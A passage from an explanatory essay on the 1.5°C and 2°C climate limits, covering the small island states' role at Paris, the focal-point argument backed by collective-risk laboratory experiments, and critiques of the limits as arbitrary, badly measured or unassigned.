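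The islands still needed support from large emitters. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led the creation of the High Ambition Coalition, which brought together vulnerable countries, the EU and the United States. Morgan and colleagues write that it cut across the usual negotiating blocs and helped to secure the agreement. The coalition weakened the division between industrialised and developing countries, because governments that opposed 1.5°C could no longer claim to do so on behalf of the poor. Australia, the islands' neighbour and largest partner, refused to back the 1.5°C limit.

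St Lucia co-facilitated a central part of the negotiations in the second week. According to Fletcher and Hare, the French hosts strongly supported the small island states, while big emitters tried to reduce 1.5°C to a non-binding aspiration. They present the result as a clear victory and call the limit legally binding, but the treaty's wording about "efforts" is weaker than that. AOSIS had asked for more. The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target at COP21* (2015) reported that on the eve of the conference the Maldives' environment minister, Thoriq Ibrahim, had called for a binding protocol "capable of limiting warming to below 1.5 degrees Celsius".

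The islands also made a concession on compensation. They won a separate article on loss and damage, the term for climate harm that adaptation cannot prevent, but the decision adopting the agreement states that the article is no basis for liability or compensation. Industrialised countries had a strong reason to insist on this. If they accepted 1.5°C and warming then exceeded it, the islands could cite a broken commitment when asking for payments, which could be enormous.

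The official texts do not present the two provisions as an exchange. But excluding liability made 1.5°C much less risky for rich countries to accept, and the United States probably would not have agreed to it otherwise. The islands kept campaigning for money, and governments agreed to a loss and damage fund in 2022, about thirty years after AOSIS first proposed one. According to EBSCO, the fund began operating in 2023.

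### The 2018 report and "political calibration"

The Paris conference also asked the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that would limit warming to that level. AOSIS had laid the groundwork in Bonn, where it asked that the lowest emissions scenario in the IPCC's next general assessment keep warming below 1.5°C by 2100. Without such a scenario, scientists would still have little to say about the level the islands cared about most.

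An earlier dispute had shown how sensitive this was. In March 2014, government delegates met in Yokohama to approve an IPCC summary that included a diagram of climate risks, with dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia, supported by Tuvalu, France and others, asked for a line at 1.5°C. Opponents said this would amount to recommending a policy. The summary's drafters offered lines at every half degree, but the delegates could not agree, and the diagram appeared without any.

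*A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) argues that the target originated in the negotiations and that the IPCC endorsed it by writing the special report. The paper calls this "political calibration", meaning that climate science and climate politics adjusted to and came to depend on each other. Governments chose a number that researchers had barely studied, then commissioned research on it. The findings made the number more authoritative, and the report's emissions figures for 2030 and 2050 gave governments new deadlines to cite. Something similar had happened with 550 ppm in the 1990s, but this time governments ordered the research directly.

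This history could support opposite conclusions. *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*, a magazine article on Cointe and Guillemot's study, concludes that the 1.5°C limit is a moral statement with no scientific calculation behind it. Climate Analytics (2018), a research institute that has long worked with small islands, regarded the special report as scientific support for what the islands had been saying for years.

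Both are partly right. Politicians chose which temperature to study, but that did not determine the findings. Researchers could have concluded that 1.5°C and 2°C would have nearly the same effects on reefs and coasts, which would have badly damaged the islands' case. The risk of calibrating research to a political target is that other limits go unstudied. A report that compares 1.5°C with 2°C can show that 1.5°C is safer without showing that it is the right limit.

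Opponents understood that the findings strengthened the case for faster cuts. *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks* (Climate Home News, 2019) describes how Saudi Arabia disputed the report's science in Bonn. The talks deadlocked and formal discussion of the findings ended, four years after the similar dispute over the expert dialogue.

### Should feasibility have counted?

Critics object that governments should not adopt a goal they have little prospect of meeting. When they miss it, people may stop believing in climate goals, including those that are still achievable. Modellers can produce scenarios that meet the goal only by assuming ever larger removals of CO2. Cointe asked in Prothom Alo's *Dreaming the impossible dream* how "an almost impossible target" had become the reference point for climate action.

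The islands first reply that 2°C would be just as harmful to them even if 1.5°C has become difficult to achieve. If governments raised the limit to match their own slow progress, it would no longer reflect what the islands can withstand. Feasibility also depends partly on what governments choose to do. Experts in the UN dialogue said that what could be achieved depended mainly on how fast countries expanded low-carbon technology. A large emitter that delays and then calls the target unrealistic has helped make it harder to meet. Fletcher and Hare argue that exceeding 1.5°C for a time would increase the duty to cut emissions, and AOSIS now asks that any overshoot be small and brief.

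This reply works well against the suggestion that 1.5°C was a mistake from the islands' point of view, but less well as advice on planning. Officials designing a sea wall or an energy system need to know how warm the world will probably become, and they cannot learn that from a survival limit.

The islands' position also depended more on feasibility than the slogan suggests. If safety had been the only test, the evidence of serious harm at 0.85°C would have justified a lower limit, and Fletcher and Hare acknowledge that 1.5°C was not "a cost-free limit". They also insist that a 1.5°C pathway is still "achievable", which they would not need to argue if feasibility were irrelevant. The 1.5°C limit is better understood as the most warming the islands could accept in a negotiation that had already begun at 2°C.

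### How small states moved the number

Small island states have about 1% of the world's population, and the International Science Council notes that lack of money and even trouble getting visas can weaken their delegations. They had no economic threat to make, but they could credibly claim that their people were the most harmed by a problem they had barely caused. Because governments decide by consensus, even a country as small as Tuvalu could also hold up a conference. But consensus helped Saudi Arabia just as much in Bonn, so it cannot explain the outcome in Paris.

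The alliance's patience with procedure probably mattered more. After its defeat at Copenhagen, the alliance secured a review, which led to an expert dialogue. The dialogue revealed a shortage of research, and the alliance made that shortage a reason for an IPCC report. Opponents could block the conclusions at one meeting, but the question came back at the next. The islands also steadily enlarged their coalition, first to the least developed countries and finally to the United States and the EU.

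Another reason may be that the 1.5°C limit, like 2°C, did not assign emissions cuts to anyone. AOSIS had earlier made much the same moral case, with some of the same allies, for the compensation fund and the 1994 protocol, and won neither. The fund would have required rich countries to pay, and the protocol would have required industrialised countries to cut emissions by 20%. A limit of 1.5°C implied even deeper cuts, but for the world as a whole.

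## The coordination case: why an agreed number can help even if it is partly arbitrary

The small island states defended 1.5°C by pointing to the harm they expected beyond it. Some researchers instead defend temperature limits mainly as a way to coordinate.

### Three ways to justify 2°C

Jaeger and Jaeger made this argument in *Three views of two degrees* (2010), a year after the Copenhagen conference. They considered three possible reasons for choosing 2°C over a nearby figure: it marks the edge of a catastrophe, it balances the costs and benefits of climate policy, or it is a focal point.

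The catastrophe view treats 2°C as a line between safety and disaster. The Jaegers tested it on two dangers. The first was a breakdown of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. The evidence pointed to a limit above 2°C, because simulations suggested that the world could avoid a breakdown if warming stayed below 2.5°C. The economic damage from a breakdown also looked modest. Fishing would suffer most, but even in Norway it made up only about 2% of gross national product. The evidence on sea-level rise, the second danger, pointed to a limit far below 2°C. In the past, sea level had changed by about 20 metres for each degree of temperature change, and some researchers thought that the greenhouse gases already in the air would eventually raise it by about 25 metres.

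The cost-benefit view puts the limit at the level where tightening it further would cost as much as the damage avoided. By 2008 Nordhaus had replaced his early guess with a calculation of this kind, which gave an optimum of about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. An EU paper of 2005 claimed that the benefits of the 2°C limit outweighed its costs, so the Jaegers applied the cost-benefit test to the EU's own figures. Lowering the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would avoid damage worth about 0.5% of world output in 2100, at a cost of about 0.07%. A benefit seven times the cost would mean that 2°C was too loose and that the best limit was 1°C or even 0.5°C.

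The Jaegers could also draw cost and benefit curves that made 2°C the best choice and fitted the numbers in the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change. But they could not show that these curves were more believable than Nordhaus's. The result depends on how much weight future damage gets and how the preferences of billions of people are combined into one measure, and economists disagree about both.

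The Jaegers argued instead that 2°C was useful as a focal point, because so many parties already expected one another to use it. It was a round number with a plausible link to the warmest climates humans had known, and after the summits of 2009 no other target had similar standing. The Jaegers acknowledged that 3°C, or 2° Fahrenheit, might have worked just as well.

They compared the limit to the 50 km/h speed limit in many European cities. Nobody can prove that 50 is better than 47 or 53. Cities choose it because it is round, and apply it to all drivers because a uniform limit leads to fewer accidents. The choice is only partly arbitrary, since a limit of 10 would make driving pointless and one of 100 would make it too dangerous. Within those bounds a city can pick a number, study the accidents that follow and adjust it, with statistics and advice from scientists.

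The comparison also shaped the Jaegers' view of overshoot. They thought warming would quite probably pass 2°C this century, but that this would not discredit the limit, just as speeding does not discredit a speed limit. They wanted temperatures to stabilise at no more than 2°C in the long run, from about 2100, if necessary by removing CO2 from the air. Governments could revise the number after several decades of serious effort. An island government would find overshoot harder to accept, because it might not get back the land and reefs it lost before temperatures came down.

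As the Jaegers acknowledged, a temperature limit differs importantly from a speed limit. Drivers can check their own speed and the police can fine anyone who goes too fast, but warming depends on everyone's combined emissions. Drivers also benefit from following the same rules as the cars around them, whereas a country may do better by free-riding, which means letting others cut emissions without cutting its own.

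The Jaegers replied that cutting emissions need not be a sacrifice. In their view, an economy can settle into more than one stable pattern, and some countries could prosper with low emissions even if their competitors did not cut theirs. They estimated that raising world investment by a tenth, or about €1.2 trillion a year, could cut emissions by at least 70% in ten years.

Their case for a focal point depends heavily on this economic claim. If low emissions become profitable once enough countries have invested in them, governments mainly need confidence that others are moving in the same direction, which a shared number can help provide. But if each country still gains by leaving the work to others, they could miss the 2°C target even if they all sincerely endorse it.

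### What people can do with a shared number

Even if a common limit does not stop free-riding, it makes pledges comparable. One government may promise to cut emissions by a percentage of a past year's level, and another to cut emissions per unit of output. Researchers can convert such pledges into tonnes, add them up and estimate the resulting warming. Cointe and colleagues liken 2°C to a "rappelling rope" for the negotiations because it brings a global, long-term problem down to a scale that policymakers can understand.

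Once someone has added up the pledges, anyone can calculate the gap between the total and the limit. This matters because governments set their own pledges. Outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker can publish the shortfall without any government's permission, and journalists can report it as a single number.

An agreed number gives countries with little power something to cite. Before the Paris Agreement, the island states had to persuade large emitters that 1.5°C mattered. Afterwards, they could quote a treaty those emitters had joined.

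A shared number can also outlast the politicians who adopted it. The EU endorsed the 2°C limit in 1996 and reaffirmed it in 2005, though voters in Britain and Germany had replaced their governing parties in between. A new government can drop its predecessor's energy policy but cannot change an international goal by itself.

For all these purposes, whether parties accept the number matters more than whether it is exactly right. Someone with good evidence for 1.9°C might do more harm than good by reopening the question. The Paris Agreement made coordination harder by including two numbers, which allows a government to measure itself against the easier one. The Jaegers had called 2 "a much better focal point than, say, 1.5", yet five years later the islands and their allies got 1.5°C into the treaty. The Jaegers seem to have overestimated the importance of a round number and underestimated that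 of organised support.

### Testing thresholds in the laboratory

Researchers have used games played for real money to study whether groups will pay to avoid a shared loss. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced one that several later teams adapted, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a repeat of the experiment, gives the rules. Six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which needs to reach €120 by the end. If the fund reaches the target, the players keep whatever they have not contributed, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%,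 depending on the version of the game.

An equal share of the target is €20, so a player who pays it keeps the other €20 of their €40 if the group succeeds. A player in a group where nobody contributes can expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Paying is clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, and most groups across the whole experiment failed. The players knew exactly how much their group had to pay, but none could be sure that the others would pay their share.

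The players in that game knew the target, and the risk varied. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg instead varied what players knew about the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they reported that fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would cause made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse.

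Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10, which stood for ordinary emissions cuts, and up to ten expensive chips at €1, which stood for removing CO2 from the air. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual warming. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

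In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, after the players had made their choices. Before buying, every player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

Barrett and Dannenberg could predict where cooperation would fail. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Suppose the group has reached the bottom of a range that is R chips wide. One more chip then lowers each player's chance of losing €15 by 1/R, so a self-interested player should buy it only if:

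15 ÷ R ≥ 0.95, which means R ≤ 15.8

With a range of 145 to 155, R is 10, and the protection from one more chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer. With a range of 140 to 160, R is 20, and that protection is worth only €0.75. The group would still gain from the purchase, since the chip protects all ten players, but its buyer would lose. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

When the range is narrow, or the threshold is certain, the game is one of coordination. A player who expects the others to pay does best by paying too, and a player who expects nobody to pay does best by keeping the money. The results matched the prediction closely:

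| Possible position of the threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss. Many players still contributed by buying the cheap chips, but these could not take the group past the threshold.

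These players chose only once, whereas governments watch one another for years. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore used a ten-round game like Milinski's, with 240 people from the University of Western Australia. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average. Those that knew only the range contributed $101, still far more than the $11 or so predicted by a model of purely self-interested players.

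Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% reached $120, compared with 30% of those that did not. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the second set of groups, who had no particular reason to aim for $120. Their average contribution of $101 gave them about a 42% chance of being safe (101 ÷ 240).

Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range. When the new range was $108 to $132, 70% of groups reached $120, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement over 30% was not statistically significant. When the new range was $84 to $156, only 40% reached $120.

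A later experiment by the same researchers models the two Paris limits more closely. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 adults online and gave each group of five a total of 200 tokens. A threshold of 100 tokens tentatively stood for 2°C, and a more demanding one of 150 tokens for 1.5°C. When the threshold was certain, every group reached 100 tokens but only 64% reached 150. When the higher threshold was uncertain, ranging from 100 to 200 tokens, only 28% reached 150.

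Knowing the threshold for certain was therefore not enough when cooperation was expensive. The researchers believe that no earlier experiment had shown this. Halfway through, they also told some groups that the threshold was probably nearer 150 than 100. Contributions rose sharply, but at most 36% of these groups reached 150, not significantly more than among groups that had faced the uncertain higher threshold from the start. Governments that planned for 2°C and later took on 1.5°C are in an uncomfortably similar position.

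### Can an agreed number replace a natural threshold?

These experiments may seem to support the use of temperature limits. Nobody knows exactly where dangerous thresholds in the climate lie, and groups cooperate badly when they don't know where a threshold is. But governments can agree on a number that is public and does not change with each new study, so they can all aim for the same point. On this account, the limit agreed at Cancún gave governments a certainty that scientists could not provide by measurement.

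But the players cooperated around a known threshold because missing it by one chip cost each of them €15. Nobody has reason to expect a comparable jump in damage at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C unless a natural threshold lies there. If governments believe that 2.01°C would be only slightly worse than 1.99°C, the limit itself gives them no reason to make the last and most expensive cuts.

The laboratory evidence favours this second interpretation, because the groups that faced uncertainty had agreed numbers too. Players in both experiments by Hurlstone and colleagues knew that the average of their proposals would be the group's target. Barrett and Dannenberg's players also proposed targets and heard one another's pledges. Yet in the version with the widest range, fewer than one in five contributed what they had pledged. In a questionnaire after the game, players who had faced wide ranges indicated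 that they had made proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. The group could miss its target without penalty, so the target was a poor replacement for a threshold that cost the players money.

Talking did help in an experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, in which three rich players had paid nothing in the early rounds while three poor players had paid the maximum. Groups were much more likely to avoid the loss if the players could then announce how much they intended to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. In another experiment, groups that had to reach an intermediate threshold halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one. The threshold was certain in both experiments, so pledges and milestones helped players who already had good reason to cooperate.

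According to the same review, groups also cooperate more when they face a dangerous threshold at an unknown level than when damage only rises gradually. Governments may therefore have made cooperation easier by describing climate change as "dangerous" beyond some level, even though they didn't know where that level was.

Governments can also attach their own penalties to a number. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that where uncertainty weakens the threat from nature, countries need some other way to deter free-riding. Their example was the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions to enforce cooperation. The Paris Agreement has no such restrictions. A temperature limit would be an awkward basis for them, because a breach would show that the world as a whole had failed but not which country to penalise.

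### From players to governments

Games with small groups are at best a rough guide to climate negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg's participants were all students, but their age is probably not the main problem. Uncertainty about the higher threshold still reduced cooperation in the online experiment, which included adults aged 18 to 79.

The larger difference is that the players spent money the experimenters had given them and learned the outcome the same day. A government spends taxpayers' money to prevent damage that may come decades later, partly in other countries. It must also answer to voters and industries at home. These differences suggest governments would find cooperation harder than the players did.

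Most of the games also gave everyone the same resources, whereas countries differ enormously in wealth and past emissions, and disputes about who should pay take up much of the negotiations. Players in the main experiments also knew the odds, because the experimenters told them that every value in the range was equally likely. Climate scientists cannot give governments such clear odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups did worse in some experiments when they did not know the odds, but that it made no significant difference in others.

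Experimenters also choose the costs in a game. Barrett and Dannenberg's critical range of 15.8 chips follows from a €15 loss and a €1 chip, and a larger loss or a cheaper chip would have widened it. Hurlstone and colleagues say they do not know whether giving up half or three-quarters of one's tokens resembles the effort needed to limit warming to 2°C or 1.5°C. If clean energy becomes cheap enough, a government may want to cut emissions for its own benefit, and uncertainty about the threshold would then matter much less.

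Some features of the games probably made cooperation harder than it is among governments. Barrett and Dannenberg identified their players only by letters, so nobody could hold a broken pledge against them afterwards. Governments negotiate under their own names every year and need one another's cooperation on trade, security and debt. If a government misses a public target, others may cooperate less with it on those issues, a penalty the experiments excluded.

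## The view that the numbers mislead: arbitrary, badly measured and assigned to nobody

Critics of the temperature limits doubt that an agreed number helps much if it is the wrong number, measures the wrong thing or leaves nobody in particular obliged to act. Most take climate change seriously, but they disagree about what is wrong with the limits, and some of their arguments conflict.

### An arbitrary number

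Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) argue in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that scientists never identified 2°C as a safe level of warming, though many people believe they did. No scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target, they write, and science alone could not have produced one, because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and for whom. They regard 2°C as a compromise between the limit governments thought they could achieve and the warming they thought they could tolerate.

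Even the best-known advocate of the 2°C limit accepts part of this view. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a German physicist, helped to launch the limit as a policy goal in the 1990s. He called it "clearly a political goal" in a 2010 interview reproduced in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014).

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. tried to show how loosely the number now rests on its original basis. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, repeats the German council's calculation with a newer estimate for the warm interval before the last ice age:

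1. He puts the pre-industrial average at 14.6°C, assuming that the world had warmed by 0.7°C by 1995.
2. The IPCC's 2021 report estimates that the warm interval was 0.5 to 1.5°C hotter than that. He takes the lower figure, which gives 15.1°C.
3. He adds the council's margin of 0.5°C and gets 15.6°C, only 1°C above the pre-industrial level.

The world has already passed that point. But the result depends on his choice in the second step. Using the upper end of the IPCC's range gives 2°C again, and using the middle gives 1.5°C. The council's method can therefore justify any limit between 1 and 2°C.

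Pielke is harsher about the lower limit, accusing scientists in *The 1.5 Degree Temperature Target is a Dead Man Walking* of justifying it after politicians had chosen it, much as Cointe and Guillemot describe. Many of the scenarios that met the limit assumed large future removals of CO2 from the air (negative emissions). In an interview, one modeller admitted being more confident of modelling 1.5°C than of the world reaching it, since "we just put more negative emissions in".

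Defenders reply that a number can be partly conventional and still rest on evidence. *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann, 2016) argues that the limits keep the climate fairly close to the conditions in which civilisation developed, and that ice sheets, coral reefs and other large systems could change drastically beyond some level of warming. It concedes that each threshold is an uncertain range and that some ranges begin below 2°C. These are good reasons for a low limit, but they do not single out 2°C or 1.5°C.

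The charge that the limit is arbitrary does not support a looser one either. Pielke's own arithmetic gives a limit of 2°C at most, and Knutti and colleagues think that people who want to avoid risk should respond to uncertainty about catastrophes with stricter action. They also considered the choice between 1.5°C and 2°C moot for the time being, because both required much the same first steps from governments. That argument was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, when the remaining budget for 1.5°C is less than four years of current emissions.

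### The wrong vital sign

A year before the Paris conference, David Victor and Charles Kennel wrote in *Nature* that governments should abandon the 2°C goal. Victor, a political scientist, had been a lead author for the IPCC, and Kennel, a physicist, had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. According to UC San Diego's *Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal*, they objected that average surface temperature had stalled since 1998, even though 93% of the extra heat was going into the oceans and the Arctic was warming rapidly. They also objected that surface temperature was only loosely connected to anything that governments and companies control.

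They wanted governments to track several "vital signs", the way a doctor checks blood pressure, heart rate and body mass. Live Science's *Climate Controversy* lists four: the CO2 concentration, ocean temperatures, temperatures at high latitudes, and extreme events.

The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied immediately in RealClimate's *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014). He pointed out that natural swings typically move the annual average temperature by less than 0.1°C, so at worst they would leave people unsure whether warming had reached 1.9, 2.0 or 2.1°C. The year 1998 was also a misleading starting point because an exceptional El Niño had made it unusually hot. Later records support him, as they show that the apparent pause in warming has ended.

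Rahmstorf thought the proposed substitutes were worse. Extreme events are rare by definition, so an index of them would fluctuate far more than global temperature. Victor and Kennel had called ocean heat a good guide to long-term risk because the deep oceans would release it over decades or centuries. Rahmstorf replied that the deep oceans would almost certainly keep absorbing heat for at least a thousand years. He later mocked the idea with an invented news report from 2027, in which world leaders celebrate a new limit of 10²⁴ joules.

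Knutti and colleagues compared several candidates too, and chose global temperature despite their doubts about 2°C. The main considerations on each side are these:

| Indicator | Main advantage | Main drawback as a target |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 concentration | Easy to measure and close to emissions | The resulting warming is uncertain |
| Ocean heat | Captures more than 90% of the extra energy | Short record and a weak link to harm on land |
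| High-latitude temperature | Responds strongly to warming | Regional projections are less certain |
| Extreme events | Close to the harm people suffer | Rare, so trends are hard to measure |
| Sea level | Directly relevant to coasts | Keeps rising for centuries after temperatures stabilise |
| Global surface temperature | Long record, and many impacts scale with it | Misses ocean acidification |

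In a reply that The New York Times published, Victor said that his critics had misunderstood the purpose. He noted that central banks use more than one indicator to set interest rates, and that the UN's Millennium Development Goals, which covered poverty, health and education, had many. Those goals, he argued, showed that people change their behaviour when an indicator responds to their efforts within a few years. Global temperature responds too slowly and depends too much on what other people do, but he was willing to keep it as one indicator among several.

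The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, whom Victor quotes, pointed out that emissions determine temperature only within a range of probabilities, but that a CO2 concentration also determines harm only within a range. With a target closer to emissions, governments know more about what to do but less about what harm they will avoid.

Rahmstorf preferred temperature partly because governments would not have to renegotiate the limit whenever scientists revised their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The 2°C limit supports his argument, since it survived after scientists sharply lowered the concentration they associated with it. But its vagueness helped it survive, and that vagueness also supports Kennel's complaint that diplomats who agree to a temperature "do not know what they are signing up to".

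The medical comparison supports monitoring more than it supports replacing the limit. A doctor uses many readings to make a diagnosis, and researchers already publish panels of climate indicators every year. Using a panel as a target would require governments to agree on a limit for each indicator and on what to do if one improved while another worsened.

### The cost of the limit

Other critics object to the limits because meeting them may cost more than the damage avoided. The best-known example is Nordhaus's 2008 calculation, which put optimal warming at about 3.5°C. Such results depend largely on the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, and the assumed damage function, a formula for the losses at each level of warming.

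A much simpler calculation than Nordhaus's shows how they work. Suppose the world would warm by 4°C without any climate policy. Let the damage at a warming of T degrees be d × T², and the cost of holding warming to T be c × (4 − T)². The sum of the two is smallest when:

T = 4c ÷ (c + d)

The best level of warming is 3.5°C if c is seven times d, and 2°C if they are equal, so damages seven times as high would justify the 2°C limit.

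A change in the discount rate could have the same effect. Damage worth $100 a century from now counts as about $2 today at a discount rate of 4% a year, but as about $14 at 2%. If people pay for emissions cuts now, the lower rate makes that damage count seven times as much against the cost of the cuts. In this example, that moves the best level of warming from 3.5°C to 2°C without any new fact about the climate.

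Economists can use market interest rates as a guide to the discount rate, but the choice also reflects how much people today think they owe to later generations. The damage function is also uncertain. Knutti and colleagues report that very hot days become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than twenty times as common with 2°C, so losses may rise much faster than temperature. Economists who assume lower discount rates and greater damage have since found optimal warming near or below 2°C, in some cases with updated versions of Nordhaus's model.

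The method also adds up losses across the whole world, so the disappearance of a small island state would barely change the result, because it would barely change global output. Knutti and colleagues ask whether a global average is acceptable if it means that half the world will "live dangerously". Someone who believes a country has a right to survive will not accept a larger gain elsewhere as a reason to let it disappear.

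These objections weaken the case for 3.5°C, but they don't show that 2°C is economically optimal. Official claims that 2°C balances costs and benefits are also weak. The economist Richard Tol criticised the EU's arguments as thin, and the Jaegers showed that the EU's own figures implied a limit of 1°C or less.

Victor and Rahmstorf also disagreed about the cost of meeting the 2°C limit. Rahmstorf cited the IPCC's median estimate that meeting it would slow annual consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points over the century, for example from 2% to 1.94%. At those rates, consumption after 90 years would be about 5% lower than otherwise, but still more than five times its starting level. The estimate leaves out the benefits of avoiding climate damage.

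Victor, who had helped write the IPCC summary, thought the figure was misleading. It came from only 14 model runs, in which all countries cooperated almost immediately and every technology was available. The runs relied heavily on power stations that would burn plants and store the CO2 underground, and Victor knew of none in operation. More realistic restrictions raised costs up to threefold, and some models then produced no scenario that met the limit.

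His criticism of the estimate is convincing, since governments had not come close to cooperating in that way. But the models could also be too pessimistic. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann cited an 86% fall in the price of solar modules since 2000 and expected renewable energy to spread faster than the IPCC's scenarios assumed.

### A promise that nobody in particular has to keep

Oliver Geden, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, is more concerned with the limit's effect on politicians than with its level. He thinks that governments often treat talk, decisions and actions as separate matters, whereas the usual defence of a target assumes that they choose it and then adopt policies to meet it. A leader can win praise for endorsing a strict limit without facing the voters and industries that would bear the cost of meeting it.

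No single country controls the temperature, so if warming passes 2°C, each government can say that it did its part and that others failed. Victor and Kennel wrote that the 2°C goal had let politicians "pretend that they are organizing for action". Victor also pointed out that the Cancún decision puts the limit in a paragraph that begins "further recognizes", before the text on what the parties agree to do. The Paris Agreement later put the limit in its statement of purpose.

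Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* disputes the claim that nobody can translate 2°C into emissions limits for countries. Researchers can do this once they adopt a principle for sharing the effort. Governments have never agreed on one, so a country can reject any share it dislikes.

In *This is the only climate target that really matters*, Geden (2016) proposes judging governments by their progress toward zero emissions instead. Each country can reach zero by itself, and the public can easily see whether its emissions are rising or falling. A minister who has promised zero must justify building another coal plant. Geden hopes countries will compete to reach zero first, and mentions Sweden's plan to get there by 2045.

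Governments have since adopted much of this idea alongside the temperature limits. Allen (2022), in *Net Zero*, reports that more than 90% of the world economy is now under some form of net-zero target, including China's for 2060 and India's for 2070.

A distant date has some of the same weaknesses as a temperature. Most of the politicians who announce a target for 2050 will have left office by then. Knutti and colleagues had warned that net-zero targets would still require people to track progress along the way. The path matters because warming depends on total CO2 emissions. If a country cuts its emissions in a straight line from 2025 to zero in 2050, it emits 12.5 times its 2025 emissions over the period. If it stays at its 2025 level until 2045 and then cuts in a straight line to zero by 2050, it still meets the target but emits 22.5 times its 2025 emissions, which is 80% more than on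 the first path.

The word "net" leaves further room for evasion. At the COP28 conference in 2023, governments called for net zero by 2050 without specifying which emissions they meant. A government can also count on future CO2 removals that may never happen. Geden's proposal still improves on a temperature limit in one respect, because a country that misses its own date cannot blame the others.

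### What one number leaves out

Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, thinks that a single global number distorts politics even when governments take it seriously. Officials come to judge policies mainly by their effect on the temperature, and give less attention to poverty, health and people's ability to cope with the climate they already have. They may then see a power station that brings electricity to a poor region only as a source of CO2. Pielke makes a related point by quoting a 1998 paper by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues. They suggested that reopening the scientific basis of climate policy might lead people to ask whether greenhouse gases were the best way to set priorities, given their close links to "human poverty, inequity, and global consumption".

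Victor and Kennel blamed the 2°C goal for the neglect of adaptation in particular. A government that officially expects to stay below 2°C will find it awkward to ask for money to prepare for 3°C. Other possible causes of the neglect are that poor countries lack money for adaptation and rich ones are reluctant to provide it. The Paris Agreement also includes adaptation among its aims, alongside limiting warming.

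Defenders of the limits accept that a single number leaves things out. According to Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann, the German council's limit on the speed of warming disappeared because politicians and others in the discussions did not take it up. The three scientists consider this tolerable because a 2°C limit also indirectly restrains the speed.

Recent measurements cast doubt on that. Human-caused warming is about 0.27°C per decade, which exceeds the council's maximum of 0.2°C even though the world is still below 2°C. Few people notice because no government adopted the limit on the rate.

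Throp and Laybourn (2023) of Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argue in *Global warming* that the 1.5°C limit hides disagreement about policy. Some people who say the limit is no longer possible mean that voters would never accept the necessary changes. Others oppose the changes themselves, especially if these would ruin their businesses. Both groups can avoid saying which policies they would support by treating a political dispute as a question about physics.

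This is a fair description of many debates about 1.5°C, but dropping the limit would probably not make people more candid. Opponents of faster cuts could just as easily call a net-zero date or a ban on new coal plants impossible. The limit at least lets others ask them what level of warming they would accept instead.

### Would the alternatives need a number too?

Throp and Laybourn would define targets by the disasters to avoid, such as simultaneous harvest failures in the main grain-growing regions or the collapse of an ice sheet. These are easier to picture than a global average temperature. But officials would still have to estimate how much warming would cause each one, which would bring back the uncertainty about thresholds that undermined cooperation in the laboratory games.

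The two also want to bring the rate of warming down to zero and then below it. Zero has an obvious meaning, which 1.5°C lacks, but the rate would be zero whether warming stopped at 1.6°C or at 3°C.

Pielke prefers the goal of ending fossil fuel use. Anyone could check progress towards it from energy statistics, though it would leave out methane from farming and CO2 from deforestation. It would also need a deadline, as would Geden's goal of net zero. Economists who reject a fixed limit generally favour a tax or price on each tonne of CO2, and they set its level using the same disputed assumptions about damage and discounting.

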